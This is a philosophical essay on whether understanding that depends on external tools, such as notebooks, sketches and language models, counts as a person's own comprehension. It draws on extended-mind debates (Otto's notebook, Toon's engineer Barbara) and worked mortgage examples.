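# Whether understanding held in external tools counts as human comprehension

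## What it means to understand something with a tool

People explain, calculate and decide with the help of external tools such as notebooks, diagrams, calculators, search engines and, more recently, language models (AI systems that learn from text and answer in words). Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about how much of the resulting understanding belongs to the person. Some hold that a notebook or diagram can literally be part of someone's thinking, while others hold that thinking stays inside the person, however heavily it relies on tools. A more practical question is what the person could still explain, or notice going wrong, if the tools failed.

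Suppose Ruth and Daniel are asked why the debt on a new mortgage shrinks so slowly. Both correctly answer that interest takes most of each early payment, because the lender charges it on the whole outstanding debt. Ruth worked this out on paper. On a thirty-year loan of $200,000 at 6 percent a year, the first month's interest is $1,000 and the monthly payment is about $1,199, which leaves $199 to reduce the debt. Daniel typed the question into a language model and read the reply off the screen. When they are then asked what would happen if the borrower paid $200 more each month, Ruth can see from her calculation that the debt would at first fall about twice as fast, but Daniel has to ask the model again.

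The difference between them is that Ruth has understanding, or comprehension, in the sense that matters here. She sees how the facts and principles fit together well enough to explain them, apply them to new cases and say what would change if something else did. Neither tool use alone nor truth can be the difference, because both of them used a tool and gave a true answer.

### Knowing on someone's word

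Daniel may well know why the debt shrinks slowly. If the language model is reliable on such questions, he knows it as a traveller knows when the train leaves after asking a clerk. The philosopher Stephen Grimm (2009), in his survey *Understanding*, gives an example of how such knowledge can fall short of understanding. A woman's knee jostles a café table and her coffee spills. Someone who hears this from a reliable witness knows the cause, but might still be unable to say whether the coffee would have spilled if the knock had been harder, or if there had been no knock at all. Grimm concedes that people who learn the cause can usually answer such questions, and with coffee it is hard to imagine anyone who couldn't.

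The gap is easier to believe in when the subject is less familiar. In *Where is the understanding?*, Adam Toon imagines a man who knows the relevant facts about a plane and also knows Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure. He may still be unable to explain why planes fly, either because he has never thought to connect the two or because he doesn't know how to find the speed of the air around the wing. Toon also mentions a mathematics pupil who accepts every step of a proof because her teacher vouches for it. She has good reason to believe that each step follows, but she doesn't see why any of them does.

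Philosophers disagree about whether a speaker can give a listener understanding or only knowledge, and the same question applies to Daniel and the screen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) covers both sides. Myles Burnyeat held that expressing knowledge often passes it to the listener, but expressing understanding normally does not. Linda Zagzebski's reason is that a person can only see connections first hand. Grimm gives a counterexample in which a colleague arrives late, says "traffic", and the listener understands at once. The example is fair, but it works because the listener already knows how traffic holds people up and supplies the connection without noticing. Whether Daniel gains understanding from an explanation on a screen likewise depends on whether he has, or goes on to build, the links between debt, interest and payment.

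A person can also see connections that aren't there. Grimm adds to the café example a shaman who believes the coffee spilled because he willed it to. People have always humoured him, so he has some evidence for his powers, and he can say consistently what would have happened had he willed otherwise. Grimm calls this subjective understanding and reserves objective understanding for people whose picture of the world is more or less correct. Philosophers disagree about how correct it must be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* reports Catherine Elgin's example of a child who believes humans descended from apes. Elgin thinks the child already has some understanding of evolution, although the belief is strictly false. Jonathan Kvanvig allows false beliefs only about peripheral parts of a subject. For anyone relying on a tool, the shaman's case is more worrying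 than the child's, because a fluent wrong answer can be as coherent as a right one. Henk de Regt argues that a feeling of insight is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

### What grasping adds

The pupil lacks what is usually called grasping, the mental act of connecting facts and principles rather than believing on someone's word that they connect. Grimm tries to explain this metaphor by looking at how people grasp things with their hands. They grasp a baseball by taking hold of it, but they grasp a simple system of levers by moving one lever and watching what else moves. Grimm thinks the mental act resembles working the levers. Someone who grasps how the parts of a system depend on one another can anticipate how a change in one part would affect the rest, even if that change never happens.

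In *The goal of explanation* (2010), as Toon summarises it, Grimm says that grasping a principle involves at least being able to apply it to the world and to anticipate how a change in one of its variables changes the others. In the mortgage principle, the debt falls each month by the payment minus the interest, which is the monthly rate times the debt. Ruth applies the principle when she puts in a monthly rate of half a percent and a debt of $200,000. She anticipates a change when she sees that halving the rate, with the payment still at $1,199, would reduce the debt by $699 in the first month instead of $199.

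Alison Hills, whose *Understanding Why* (2016) describes understanding as a kind of "cognitive control", has a longer list. Let p be the fact to explain and q the reason for it. Let p′ and q′ be a similar fact and its reason. On Hills's account, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, a person who understands why p can:

- follow someone else's explanation of why p;
- explain why p in their own words;
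- draw the conclusion that p, or that p is probable, from q;
- draw the conclusion that p′, or that p′ is probable, from q′;
- give q as the right explanation when they learn that p;
- give q′ as the right explanation when they learn that p′.

Daniel can probably follow the model's explanation and might manage to reword it. Applying it to similar cases is harder. Suppose he hears about a credit-card debt that hardly shrinks although the cardholder pays the minimum every month. To explain it, he has to see that interest is using up most of the payment there too, and a memorised sentence about mortgages won't help him see that. On the plainest reading of Hills, someone who lacks any one of the six abilities doesn't understand why p. She softens this by allowing that people have the abilities to different degrees, and that some cases may require further ones. Treating understanding as a matter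 of degree seems right for Daniel, who has at least some ability.

Both accounts rely mainly on the ability to handle new cases. A car mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen, which is better evidence of understanding than any recital of how engines work. But the two lists leave open whether Ruth may keep her sheet of paper in front of her while she exercises the abilities, which matters a good deal for tools.

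### A state or an ability

The answer depends partly on what understanding is. Many philosophers treat it as the mental state of seeing the connections, which enables a person to do all these things. Others, including Hasok Chang and Petri Ylikoski, treat it as the ability to do them. Toon points out that the ability view has two versions. In the first, to understand is simply to perform well, so it makes no sense to ask whether understanding is inside or outside the head. In the second, an underlying state or process explains the good performance, so we can still ask where that state or process is.

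Christoph Kelp has tried to separate understanding from ability with a thought experiment. He imagines a being that knows everything, including which facts follow from which, but never draws an inference or makes a prediction. Kelp thinks this being understands everything, and concludes that understanding cannot require doing these things. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, defenders of the ability view can reject the premise that knowing everything brings understanding. They could also say that an unused ability is still an ability.

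Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding*, argues that the abilities involved in understanding are the same kind of cognitive ability that ordinary knowledge requires. Even knowing that a traffic light is red takes an ability, since a person who knows it would have got the colour right had the light been green. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, also counts understanding as knowledge, though he thinks that grasping differs from the mental act that often goes with knowing. Whether or not what Ruth has is a kind of knowledge, it is more than the one sentence she and Daniel share.

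For tools, it does matter whether understanding is a state or an ability. The ability to cycle belongs to the cyclist, even though it requires a bicycle. If understanding is a similar ability, it seems to be Ruth's even though she depends on paper. If it is a state, there is a further question of where that state is located. Toon argues that when an engineer can explain a motion only while sketching it, part of the state is on the page.

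### Where the thinking happens

Toon's argument draws on a wider dispute, for which long multiplication is the standard example. Few people can multiply 567 by 843 in their heads. On paper, they break the problem into easy ones, such as 3 times 7, and keep the results in columns. All sides accept that description. Defenders of extended cognition add that devices outside the body can be literal parts of a person's thinking, so the pen and paper are part of the calculating, just as the neurons are. Defenders of embedded cognition, which Robert Rupert set out in 2004, reply that the calculating depends heavily on the paper but takes place only inside the person. Watching someone multiply will not settle the dispute, because both sides expect the same marks on the page and the same answer.

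The extended mind thesis goes further than extended cognition by claiming that lasting mental states such as beliefs can be partly located in outside devices. Its best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps the addresses he needs in a notebook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* distinguishes this thesis from the claim that a person's surroundings help determine what a thought is about. Donald Davidson's comparison with sunburn illustrates the difference. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the sunburn is on the skin. A mental state's identity could likewise depend on the outside world even though the state is entirely inside the person.

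Researchers in distributed cognition, a tradition Edwin Hutchins pioneered, instead study a group of people and instruments as a single system and trace how information moves through it. On a ship, they might follow a bearing from the sailor who reads it to the colleague who plots it on the chart. Miłkowski, Clowes and colleagues (2018), in *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, stress that such a system need not have any one person's mind at its centre. It can also have properties that none of its members has.

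*Cognitive Offloading* (2016), a review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, defines the term as using physical action to reduce the mental work a task requires. Examples include setting a phone reminder and tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture. Psychologists study what prompts people to offload and how it affects their thinking afterwards.

Extended and embedded cognition are rival claims about what a mind is made of. Work on distributed cognition describes what a system does, and work on offloading describes how people behave. Evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. Storing appointments in a phone does not make the phone part of anyone's mind. A crew with a chart can fix the ship's position even if no single sailor could explain the whole procedure. Miłkowski and colleagues want researchers to use these approaches as hints about where to look for mechanisms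 rather than treat them as competing yes-or-no theories. This is good advice for explaining how a job gets done, but it doesn't help determine what any one participant understands, which matters when one participant has to make the decision.

### Four questions

Choosing between extended and embedded cognition would not settle Daniel's case. He and the language model form a person-plus-tool system, meaning a person and the external device they are using, considered as one unit. Whether the understanding in such a system is the person's own depends on four more specific questions.

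A claim of understanding can be about a person, a person together with a tool, or a group. Toon notes that philosophers usually have an individual in mind, although people naturally say that scientists at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, understand why fundamental particles have mass. "Daniel and his language model can explain mortgages" may be true even if "Daniel can explain mortgages" is false. Problems arise when people cite evidence for one of these claims to support the other.

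Understanding something with a tool depends less on how many steps the person carries out than on whether they carry out the ones that connect the principle to the case. A calculator could do all of Ruth's multiplying without reducing her understanding. But if a program also determined that interest has to come off the payment before the debt can fall, she would have lost the step that makes her account an explanation.

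An aided test measures which new questions a person can answer with the tool, and an unaided test measures which ones the same person can answer without it. The questions have to be new because anyone can repeat an old answer. Without her sheet, Ruth may not arrive at $699, but she can still say that a lower rate would speed things up. Daniel may do as well as Ruth on the aided test but be unable to answer any questions on the unaided one.

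One test of understanding is whether the person can tell when the tool is wrong. If the language model had replied that an extra $200 a month makes almost no difference, Ruth would have objected, while Daniel would have passed the answer on. This ability is separate from the ability to answer new questions. A person can get every answer right while the tool works and not notice when it starts giving wrong answers. People can also often see that a proposed solution fails without being able to find one that works.

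Much the same questions apply to the claim that humans can still comprehend advanced AI systems. People who make this claim increasingly expect AI tools to help, for instance by having one model explain or check another's work for a human overseer. If the claim means only that people with AI assistants can produce correct explanations on request, then Daniel's position satisfies it. But an overseer may have to decide whether to trust a system, correct it or switch it off, and the assistant's explanation may be coherent but wrong. Requiring overseers to work without tools would be too strict, as it would be for Ruth, but they do need to understand enough to ask the next question themselves and to have some idea of what a wrong answer would look like.

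## Otto's notebook and belief outside the head

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that Otto's notebook is part of his mind. They first try to show that thinking can happen partly outside the body, and then make a similar claim about beliefs.

### From Tetris to the museum

The first stage uses Tetris, a computer game in which the player fits falling shapes into gaps. To find out whether a shape will fit, a player can imagine it turned or press a button to turn it on the screen. Clark and Chalmers cite the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who found that a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 100 on the screen, plus 200 to select the button. Kirsh and Maglio also found that players often press the button to discover whether a shape fits, not only to position it. They call this an epistemic action,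 one that changes the world to make a mental task easier.

Now suppose a player has a brain implant that turns the image as fast as the computer does. Clark and Chalmers think the implant's work would be part of the player's thinking. The button does the same work, and the only difference they find is that it is outside the skull. Excluding it for that reason would assume that thinking happens only inside the head, which is the point in dispute. They therefore propose what Clark later named the parity principle: if something outside the head does a job that we would readily call thinking if it happened inside the head, it is part of the thinking.

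The second stage moves from processes to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto hears about it too, finds the address in his notebook and walks there. Inga surely believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Philosophers call this a standing belief, as opposed to an occurrent one, which a person is thinking at that moment. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also had the standing belief before he opened the notebook. The entry was there when he needed it, and together with his wish to see the exhibition it explains why he went to 53rd Street, just as Inga's memory and her wish explain why she did.

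"The Extended Mind" also describes Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote the wrong address for the museum in his notebook, and so walks to 51st Street. If Twin Otto believes that the museum is on 51st Street while Otto believes that it is on 53rd, the difference between their beliefs has to be in the notebooks.

A common objection is that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, and formed a belief about the street when he read it. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later essay answering critics, Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step" and replies that we could equally describe Inga as believing only that her memory holds the address. Nobody describes her that way, because she uses her memory without forming beliefs about it, and Otto is so used to his notebook that he uses it the same way. This reply works for Otto as described, but it would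 not work for someone who stops to wonder whether the answer might be written down somewhere.

Much therefore depends on how Otto uses the notebook. Clark and Chalmers list four features of the case, the access and trust conditions:

- Otto uses the notebook regularly and rarely acts without it when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically endorses what he reads there.
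- He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers have doubts about the fourth condition, because people may acquire ordinary beliefs without consciously endorsing them, for instance through subliminal perception, but they are confident that the other three matter. In 1998 they wrote that the Internet would probably fail several of the conditions, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. Smartphones have since given many people the regular use and easy access that were rare then. Clark leaves out the fourth condition in *Memento's Revenge* but still rules out Google on a phone, because people do not automatically endorse what it finds.

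### Dependence and parthood

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that being coupled to a thinker does not make a thing part of the thinking. Otto's recall depends on the notebook, but processes often depend on things that are not part of them. Rupert's *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004) draws a comparison with Germany's invasion of Poland, which nobody can fully understand without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, even though that economy was not part of the invasion.

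Otto depends on the pavement as well as his notebook to reach the museum, which is a good objection to anyone who argues from dependence alone that the notebook is part of his mind. Clark and Chalmers also argue that the notebook entry plays the same role for Otto as a stored memory plays for Inga. The pavement doesn't play that role, because it doesn't carry the information that guides him. The disagreement is then about whether the entry and the memory do play the same role.

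Adams and Aizawa give two reasons for thinking that the entries in Otto's notebook are not beliefs. One is that ink marks have meaning only because people have agreed on conventions for reading them, while brain states have meaning of their own. Clark answers that people also think with conventional symbols in their heads, such as when they imagine the overlapping circles of a Venn diagram. He also quotes Adams and Aizawa admitting that it is unclear how far every state in a cognitive process must have meaning of its own, so they cannot exclude the notebook on this ground alone.

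Their other reason is that human memory follows regular patterns, such as better recall of the first and last items on a list, and that no such patterns are likely to hold for notebooks, photo albums and address files. Rupert develops this with experiments on memory. People who have learned from one list that John is married to Sally are slower to learn from a later list that he is now married to Mary. Someone who writes both lists down should have no such trouble. Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower found that people remember a pair of words such as "cow" and "ball" better if they make up their own sentence linking them than if they read one. Rupert points out that there is no reason to expect the same advantage when people can look the pair up.

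Clark accepts that notebooks and memories work differently internally. He thinks the differences don't matter, because his claim is only about what the information does once Otto retrieves it. The loose standard that he and Chalmers favour is met if Otto generally trusts the information and it guides his choices and reasoning in roughly the usual way. Clark admits he has no further argument for anyone who finds that standard too loose.

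Rupert's experiments show that a psychologist who studies forgetting should distinguish Inga's memory from Otto's notebook, but not that someone explaining why Otto turned into 53rd Street must do so. Rupert also argues that embedded cognition can explain everything in the case without changing what we ordinarily mean by a mind. If two theories explain the same facts, he prefers the one that requires less revision. Clark replies that a science covering both brains and devices may yet justify this revision, and he sees the beginnings of one in research on human-computer interaction. His hope is reasonable, but the burden of proof is still on him.

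### Who believes the telephone directory?

The most damaging objection is that the conditions count far too much as belief. Rupert imagines that Otto can always ring directory enquiries, does so whenever he needs a number, gets through easily and accepts whatever the operator tells him. By the first three conditions, Otto already has a belief about what each listed person's number is. That is absurd, and the same would be true of almost anyone with a telephone.

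This problem is called "cognitive bloat", and Carter and Czarnecki, in *Extended Knowledge-How*, call it the most notable objection to extended beliefs. Mark Sprevak traces it to the idea that anything that plays the right role is a belief. He argues that if we describe the role loosely enough for Martians with very different brains to have beliefs, then the contents of a library will also count as beliefs of someone who has just walked in.

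The fourth condition would solve the problem, since Otto has never consciously endorsed the numbers of strangers. Rupert thinks Clark and Chalmers cannot comfortably use it, because conscious endorsement takes place inside the head, and requiring it gives the inner part of the system a special authority. Once they grant that, it seems more natural to say that Otto uses the notebook than that it is part of him.

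Defenders of the extended mind thesis would still do better to keep the condition that a person must first have accepted the information. The thesis says only that part of a belief can lie outside the head, which is compatible with that condition. Rupert concedes this, though he thinks the condition weakens the case for preferring extended to embedded cognition. He adds that endorsement must involve some grasp of what the words mean, since a person can fill an enormous database with one keystroke. So the condition that keeps the telephone directory out of Otto's mind also requires him to do some mental work before storing anything in the notebook.

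Carter and Czarnecki describe another way out: giving up extended beliefs but keeping extended processes. Looking something up could be part of Otto's thinking even if the entry is not a belief while the notebook is shut. The case for this relies on two-way interaction. Otto writes entries, the entries affect what he does, and what he does leads him to write more. A person who only follows instructions from an external signal would not form a single system with it. This approach avoids the explosion of beliefs but supports a weaker conclusion, because, as Carter and Czarnecki note, a fact that someone learns through a partly external process is not itself external.

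### A narrower self

Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, agrees with Clark and Chalmers that Otto's notebook entries have the same status as standing beliefs. Unlike them, she concludes that neither belongs to the self in the strict sense. Only occurrent states do, such as the thoughts and sensations a person is having now. Standing beliefs count as mental only because they can become occurrent or influence occurrent states.

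In one of her arguments, Gertler imagines Elsa, whose thoughts an evil demon controls. The demon is always present, Elsa receives its messages without effort, and she cannot help accepting them. To meet the fourth condition, Gertler adds that Elsa once mistook the demon for a kind creature and let it choose her beliefs. By these conditions, the demon would be part of Elsa's mind. Yet if Elsa reads Descartes and wonders whether a demon is controlling her, she is surely wondering about something outside herself.

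The Elsa case is a weaker objection to Clark and Chalmers' conditions than it seems. Their fourth condition, as they word it, requires Elsa to have endorsed the information itself, but she endorsed only the demon that gives her the beliefs. The case is still a problem for anyone who drops that condition, as Clark does. It also shows that none of the conditions requires the source to be reliable.

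Gertler's other main case is Ingo, Otto's twin, who also has Alzheimer's disease. The brothers share one notebook, trust each other's entries and can't tell who wrote what. If the entries are beliefs, the two men share the same beliefs, and neither has any special access to his own. Clark replies to this kind of worry that private access to memory may be only an accident of biology. He argues that if scientists found a way for someone else to tap into his memories now and then, the memories would still be his.

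Clark and Chalmers had anticipated a position like Gertler's and rejected it as extreme, because it reduces a person to a bundle of passing states. Gertler replies that cars from one factory form a real class because they have a common origin, although the factory is not a car. Similarly, a lasting body could unite a person's thoughts without its stored beliefs being part of the self.

Gertler's view is hard to apply to understanding, whatever its merits as an account of the self. Ruth doesn't stop understanding mortgages when she thinks about lunch. We credit her mostly with what she could explain if someone asked. Any account of understanding has to include lasting mental states, so we can't avoid the question about Otto by counting only occurrent ones.

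### Storing a fact and grasping it

If the argument succeeds, it shows that a stored belief can lie partly outside the head. Otto's belief is a single fact, an address, and he only has to act on it, not grasp how it connects with anything else.

In an example Clark discusses, the philosopher Terry Dartnall imagines having a chip in his head that gives him access to a treatise on nuclear physics. He still would not know any nuclear physics, and the text might even be in a language he can't read. Clark replies that Otto's notebook was never supposed to think on its own, and that ordinary memory can also hold text without comprehension. Clark says he could memorize a Latin passage without understanding it, and we would still count this as acquiring some kind of knowledge.

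That may be a good defence of the notebook as memory, but anyone who makes it has accepted that the notebook doesn't supply understanding. Someone who recites a Latin passage by rote can't explain it or say what would follow if it were false. Dartnall's chip, like the memorised Latin, is inside the skull. If the parity principle is right that location makes no difference, a text that gives no understanding inside the head gives none in a notebook either.

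Clark himself notes that entries in a notebook stay as they are, while memories keep merging and reorganising out of sight. He can dismiss this difference for addresses, but it is more serious for understanding, because something other than the notebook has to connect the entries. Suppose Otto has copied down that most of each early mortgage payment goes to interest. He may well meet the four conditions for believing it. But if someone asks him what halving the interest rate would do, he has to apply the principle to a new case, which the notebook entry can't do for him.

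The Tetris stage is more promising because the external part actively helps solve the problem. Toon's engineer, who can explain a motion only while sketching it, is a case of that kind. But the engineer's case needs its own argument, and Otto's standing belief about a street doesn't provide one.

The thesis would also change what an unaided test measures. Clark and Chalmers say that removing the external part of such a system reduces what it can do, just as removing part of a brain would. If so, Otto may have believed the address even if he can't give it without his notebook, just as Inga may have believed it even if she can't give it after a head injury. The test is still useful because anyone relying on Otto to find his way needs to know what he can do if he loses the notebook, whether or not it counts as part of his mind.

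### Language models and automatic trust

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), published in *Nature Communications*, Clark argues that it is basic human nature to build hybrid thinking systems out of biological and non-biological parts, and that recognising this should change how we see both the threats and the promises of AI. Even if he is right about human nature, that does not settle whether a particular person's use of a language model meets the conditions.

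*ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) describes a language model connected to an external database, but doesn't answer whether understanding held in external tools counts as human comprehension. The system, called Digital Andy, combines one of OpenAI's GPT models with a database of 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words in all. When a user types a question, an app finds the passages closest to it in meaning and sends them to the model along with the question. Without the passages, and with only a standard instruction to be helpful, the model answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the Germanic origins of the name. With the passages, it identified Otto as the man with the notebook.

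Smart and colleagues ask whether the database is to the model what the notebook is to Otto. One difference is that the model had already learned something about Clark's work in training, and could identify Otto without the database when told to impersonate Clark. They don't think this matters much, since Inga could also use a notebook for an address she remembers. The other difference is that Otto opens his own notebook, while in Digital Andy the app looks things up and the model only receives the result. Largely for this reason they conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended system, though they say in a footnote that they disagree among themselves and that this is the lead author's view. Systems in which the model itself starts the search would avoid this problem. But in all these versions, the thinking that might extend into a database is the model's. Showing that it does would not show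 that the person typing the questions has an extended mind or understands the answers.

Suppose Daniel, who had the mortgage question, consults a language model about everything, always has it on his phone and believes whatever it tells him. He meets the first three conditions but not the fourth. It is hard to see how he could meet it, because the model composes its answer only when he asks, so there is no earlier entry for him to have endorsed. If we drop the fourth condition, Daniel already believes the answer to every question he might ever ask, which is the telephone directory problem on a much larger scale. If we keep it, an answer becomes his belief only when he reads and accepts it, and by then it is in his head in the ordinary way. A saved conversation that he has read, accepted and often returns to would be much closer to Otto's notebook.

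Kim Sterelny raised a different problem, which concerns the third condition. He objected that notebooks lie in a shared space where other people can tamper with them, so sensible users stay on their guard. Clark answered that Otto is not on his guard, and that this is partly why the notebook counts as part of his mind. If Otto noticed someone altering the entries and became cautious, the notebook would then stop being part of his mind.

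Language models give good reason for caution. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that these systems tend to express high confidence whether or not they are right, and that automatic endorsement is a well-documented error among people working with AI. They cite an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. Blanket distrust is not a remedy, because radiologists in another study gave correct AI predictions too little weight and, on average, did no better with them.

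Margondai and colleagues conclude that a well-used language model fails the classical conditions and is "consulted, not extended". Daniel comes closer to having an extended mind than a careful user does, but unlike the careful user, he would pass on a wrong answer. This is consistent, because beliefs can be false wherever they are held, as Twin Otto's is. Satisfying the trust condition is therefore no evidence of understanding, and it works against the ability to notice when the tool is wrong, which understanding should provide.

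One response is to change the conditions. José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold (2019) write about "AI extenders", a category that, as Margondai and colleagues describe it, does not require automatic endorsement. Hernández-Orallo and Vold warn that people may lose the abilities they extend, become dependent on the system or be manipulated through it. Margondai and colleagues suggest separating the notebook kind of extension from an "adaptive" kind, in which users adjust their trust to how reliable the system is. Clark, too, writing with White and colleagues in *Shifting boundaries, extended minds* (2025), finds the old conditions ill-suited to smart homes and classrooms, where networked devices learn about people and act in the background without being consulted.

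New conditions may well describe these technologies better, but they would not make the model's understanding the user's own, because a language model can take over much more than storage. *The extended hollowed mind* argues that comparisons with calculators and search engines are fair when people hand over a routine procedure or a search for information, but misleading when they hand over drawing a subject together. In Daniel's case, the model connected the principle to the mortgage, and that remains true even if he trusts the model or we call it an extender.

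Adjusted trust can also be automatic for some tasks. A user who knows that a tool is reliable at arithmetic may reasonably accept its sums without checking them, as people do with a calculator, and still question its explanation of why a debt behaves as it does. For the sums, that user meets the third condition about as well as Otto does.

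## An engineer who can explain only with pen and paper

Barbara, the aeronautical engineer in Toon's *Where is the understanding?*, once attended lectures on Dutch roll, a motion in which an aircraft's nose swings from side to side while its wings rock. When Tom asks her why planes do this, she remembers the relevant principles and the relevant facts about the plane, but she needs pen and paper to connect them. She writes some simplified equations, sketches a plane tilted to one side and draws small arrows around the wings to show how it will move. Then she sketches the plane as it will be a moment later.

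Her sketches might show a gust turning the nose to the left. The right wing then moves forward faster than the left and gets more lift, so the plane rolls to the left. The tail fin pushes the nose back, but it swings too far, and the sequence repeats to the right. This is only an outline, and the equations of motion fill a page of the notes for a graduate course at MIT, so it is not surprising that an engineer would need paper.

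Toon thinks nobody would hesitate to say that Barbara understands Dutch roll. She knows the facts and principles and grasps how they fit together. But she can grasp this only by drawing, annotating and inspecting marks on paper, so he concludes that part of the grasping happens on the page. Everyone accepts that scientists use paper to find explanations and communicate them, but Toon claims that the paper can also be part of the understanding itself. He admits that Barbara is invented and that only empirical work could show whether real scientists are like her, though the difficulty of doing long multiplication in one's head makes her believable.

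### Doubts about Barbara

Toon rejects the view that anyone who has to scribble to explain something doesn't really understand it. He argues that we don't say that people who need paper can't do arithmetic, only that they can't do mental arithmetic. He adds that if understanding couldn't depend on any material support, scientists would understand much less of the world than we think. That conclusion would be unwelcome but could still be true, so the comparison with arithmetic is the better reply. We already describe what a person can do with paper separately from what they can do without it, and both descriptions can be correct.

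A critic might also say that Barbara is only following a routine. Someone who had memorised the lecture diagrams could reproduce them in order without seeing why one leads to the next. In reply, Toon has Tom ask what would happen if the wings were swept back, as on a military jet. Barbara can work this out as long as she has her pen. (On a swept-wing plane, the wing that swings forward meets the air more squarely and gains even more lift, so the plane rolls harder.) Toon also points out that people can follow a memorised routine without paper, so needing paper is not a sign of rote learning. He is right, but the evidence that Barbara understands is her answer about swept wings, not her first sketches. The critic would be right about a real engineer who could draw only the standard cycle.

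One objection is that Barbara may have done all the thinking in her head and drawn the pictures only to communicate it to Tom. Toon replies that this denies what research on tasks like long multiplication suggests, which is that paper changes the task instead of just recording the result. He could have replied more simply that if the drawings were only for Tom, Barbara could work out the answer without them, and in the example she can't. Researchers could check this with real engineers by asking a question that needs only a one-word answer, such as whether the plane will roll left or right, and comparing their answers with and without paper.

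An anonymous referee suggested a subtler objection to Toon, that Barbara has an inner disposition to grasp Dutch roll in the right circumstances before she draws anything, and that paper is one of those circumstances, like the oxygen in the room. The comparison with oxygen is poor, because a little more or less oxygen would not change which way Barbara thinks the plane will roll, whereas a reversed arrow on her sketch would. Still, this doesn't prove that the sketch is part of her thinking. A thermometer reading affects what a nurse concludes, but few people would call the thermometer part of the nurse's mind. The case for the sketch is stronger because Barbara makes it herself and uses each arrow to work out the next.

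The referee's objection continues that once Barbara has finished drawing, her grasp of Dutch roll is in her head and she can throw the paper away. Toon asks why we should assume that she ever copies the sketches into her head. We could test whether she does by covering the page and asking her about the swept wings. Some engineers will be able to answer, and the objection is right about them, but others will have to draw again. Many will probably be like Ruth without her sheet, able to say which way things would change but not by how much. Toon's argument then applies only to what they have to work out again on paper.

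### The embedded reading

A defender of embedded cognition can accept Toon's example but reject his conclusion. On this view, Barbara's thinking consists of reading the sketch, recalling a principle, deciding where the next arrow goes and noticing when two arrows conflict, all of which happen inside her. The sketch supports her thinking by keeping earlier results in view, so she has to handle only one step at a time. Toon says the embedded view would make her understanding a hybrid of mental and non-mental parts. Its defenders can say more simply that understanding is an ability that belongs to Barbara, even though she needs paper to exercise it, as a cyclist needs a bicycle.

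Toon objects that this option breaks understanding into pieces. An engineer who used diagrams would be exercising a visual skill and one who used formulas a different skill, whereas on the extended view, both grasp the connections. This is his weakest argument, because both engineers can answer the same questions about what would happen if the plane were different, and that seems to unify their understanding enough.

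Toon also thinks that Barbara helps the extended side more than Otto does. Many people resist saying that Otto believes what is in his notebook, but nobody minds saying that Barbara understands Dutch roll. However, they are crediting Barbara, not Barbara and a sheet of paper, and the embedded view allows that too. Her case removes one objection to the extended view without providing evidence for it. Toon doesn't claim to have settled the matter, but he argues that, whichever side is right, researchers who want to know how scientists understand things should study them with their usual tools available.

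Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, avoid the question of where understanding is located by equating it with performance. They measure a person's understanding by the number and precision of the correct conclusions the person can draw about what would happen if things were different. By this standard, Barbara understands Dutch roll well with a pen and less well without one. The standard is practical, but it measures the abilities of whatever produces the answers. If that is a person with a language model, good answers are weak evidence of the person's own understanding.

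In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues distinguish the question of whether graduates with access to pencil and paper understand logic from the question of whether a person and ChatGPT understand it as a unit. Barbara is like the graduates, because her paper contains nothing about Dutch roll until she writes it.

### Tom and the web course

Toon has to explain why his argument doesn't make Tom an expert as well. Suppose Tom is sitting at a computer with the web address of MIT's aeronautics course. He has access to all the information about Dutch roll, and given enough time he might work through it and grasp the explanation, but he plainly doesn't understand Dutch roll now. Toon gives some rough reasons. Tom can't easily get at what he needs and is unlikely to endorse it automatically, so the course fails the access and trust conditions for extended belief. He would also be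 slow and hesitant, which makes people less willing to say someone understands.

These reasons give the right answer about Tom, but they fail if we change the case slightly. Suppose he instead asks a language model, gets a clear answer in seconds, automatically endorses it and reads it aloud without hesitating. None of the reasons now counts against him, but if he still has no idea why the right wing gains lift, he doesn't understand Dutch roll. Now suppose that Barbara takes twenty minutes over the swept wings because she distrusts her first sketch, finds an arrow pointing the wrong way and starts again. Her slowness and distrust would count against her, even though she understands Dutch roll very well.

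The important difference between Barbara and Tom is who applies the principles to the plane. Barbara does it herself, however long it takes her, while the language model does it for Tom, as the lecturers who wrote the web course did before. Toon describes grasping as making, changing and inspecting equations and sketches, which supports this explanation better than the one he gives.

It also helps with a case Toon finds harder to judge, in which Barbara needs a prompt card to remember the equations. He is inclined to say that she would still understand in some cases. That seems right if the card contains only the equations, because she still has to apply them. If it also contained the finished sketches with all the arrows, her case would be much closer to Tom's.

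Speed is still useful evidence of understanding. Toon notes that if people assure us that they understand something and then rack their brains for half an hour, we begin to wonder whether they understood it in the first place. They may have worked out the explanation only during that half hour, which is a reason to doubt that they understood it at the start, but not that they understand it at the end.

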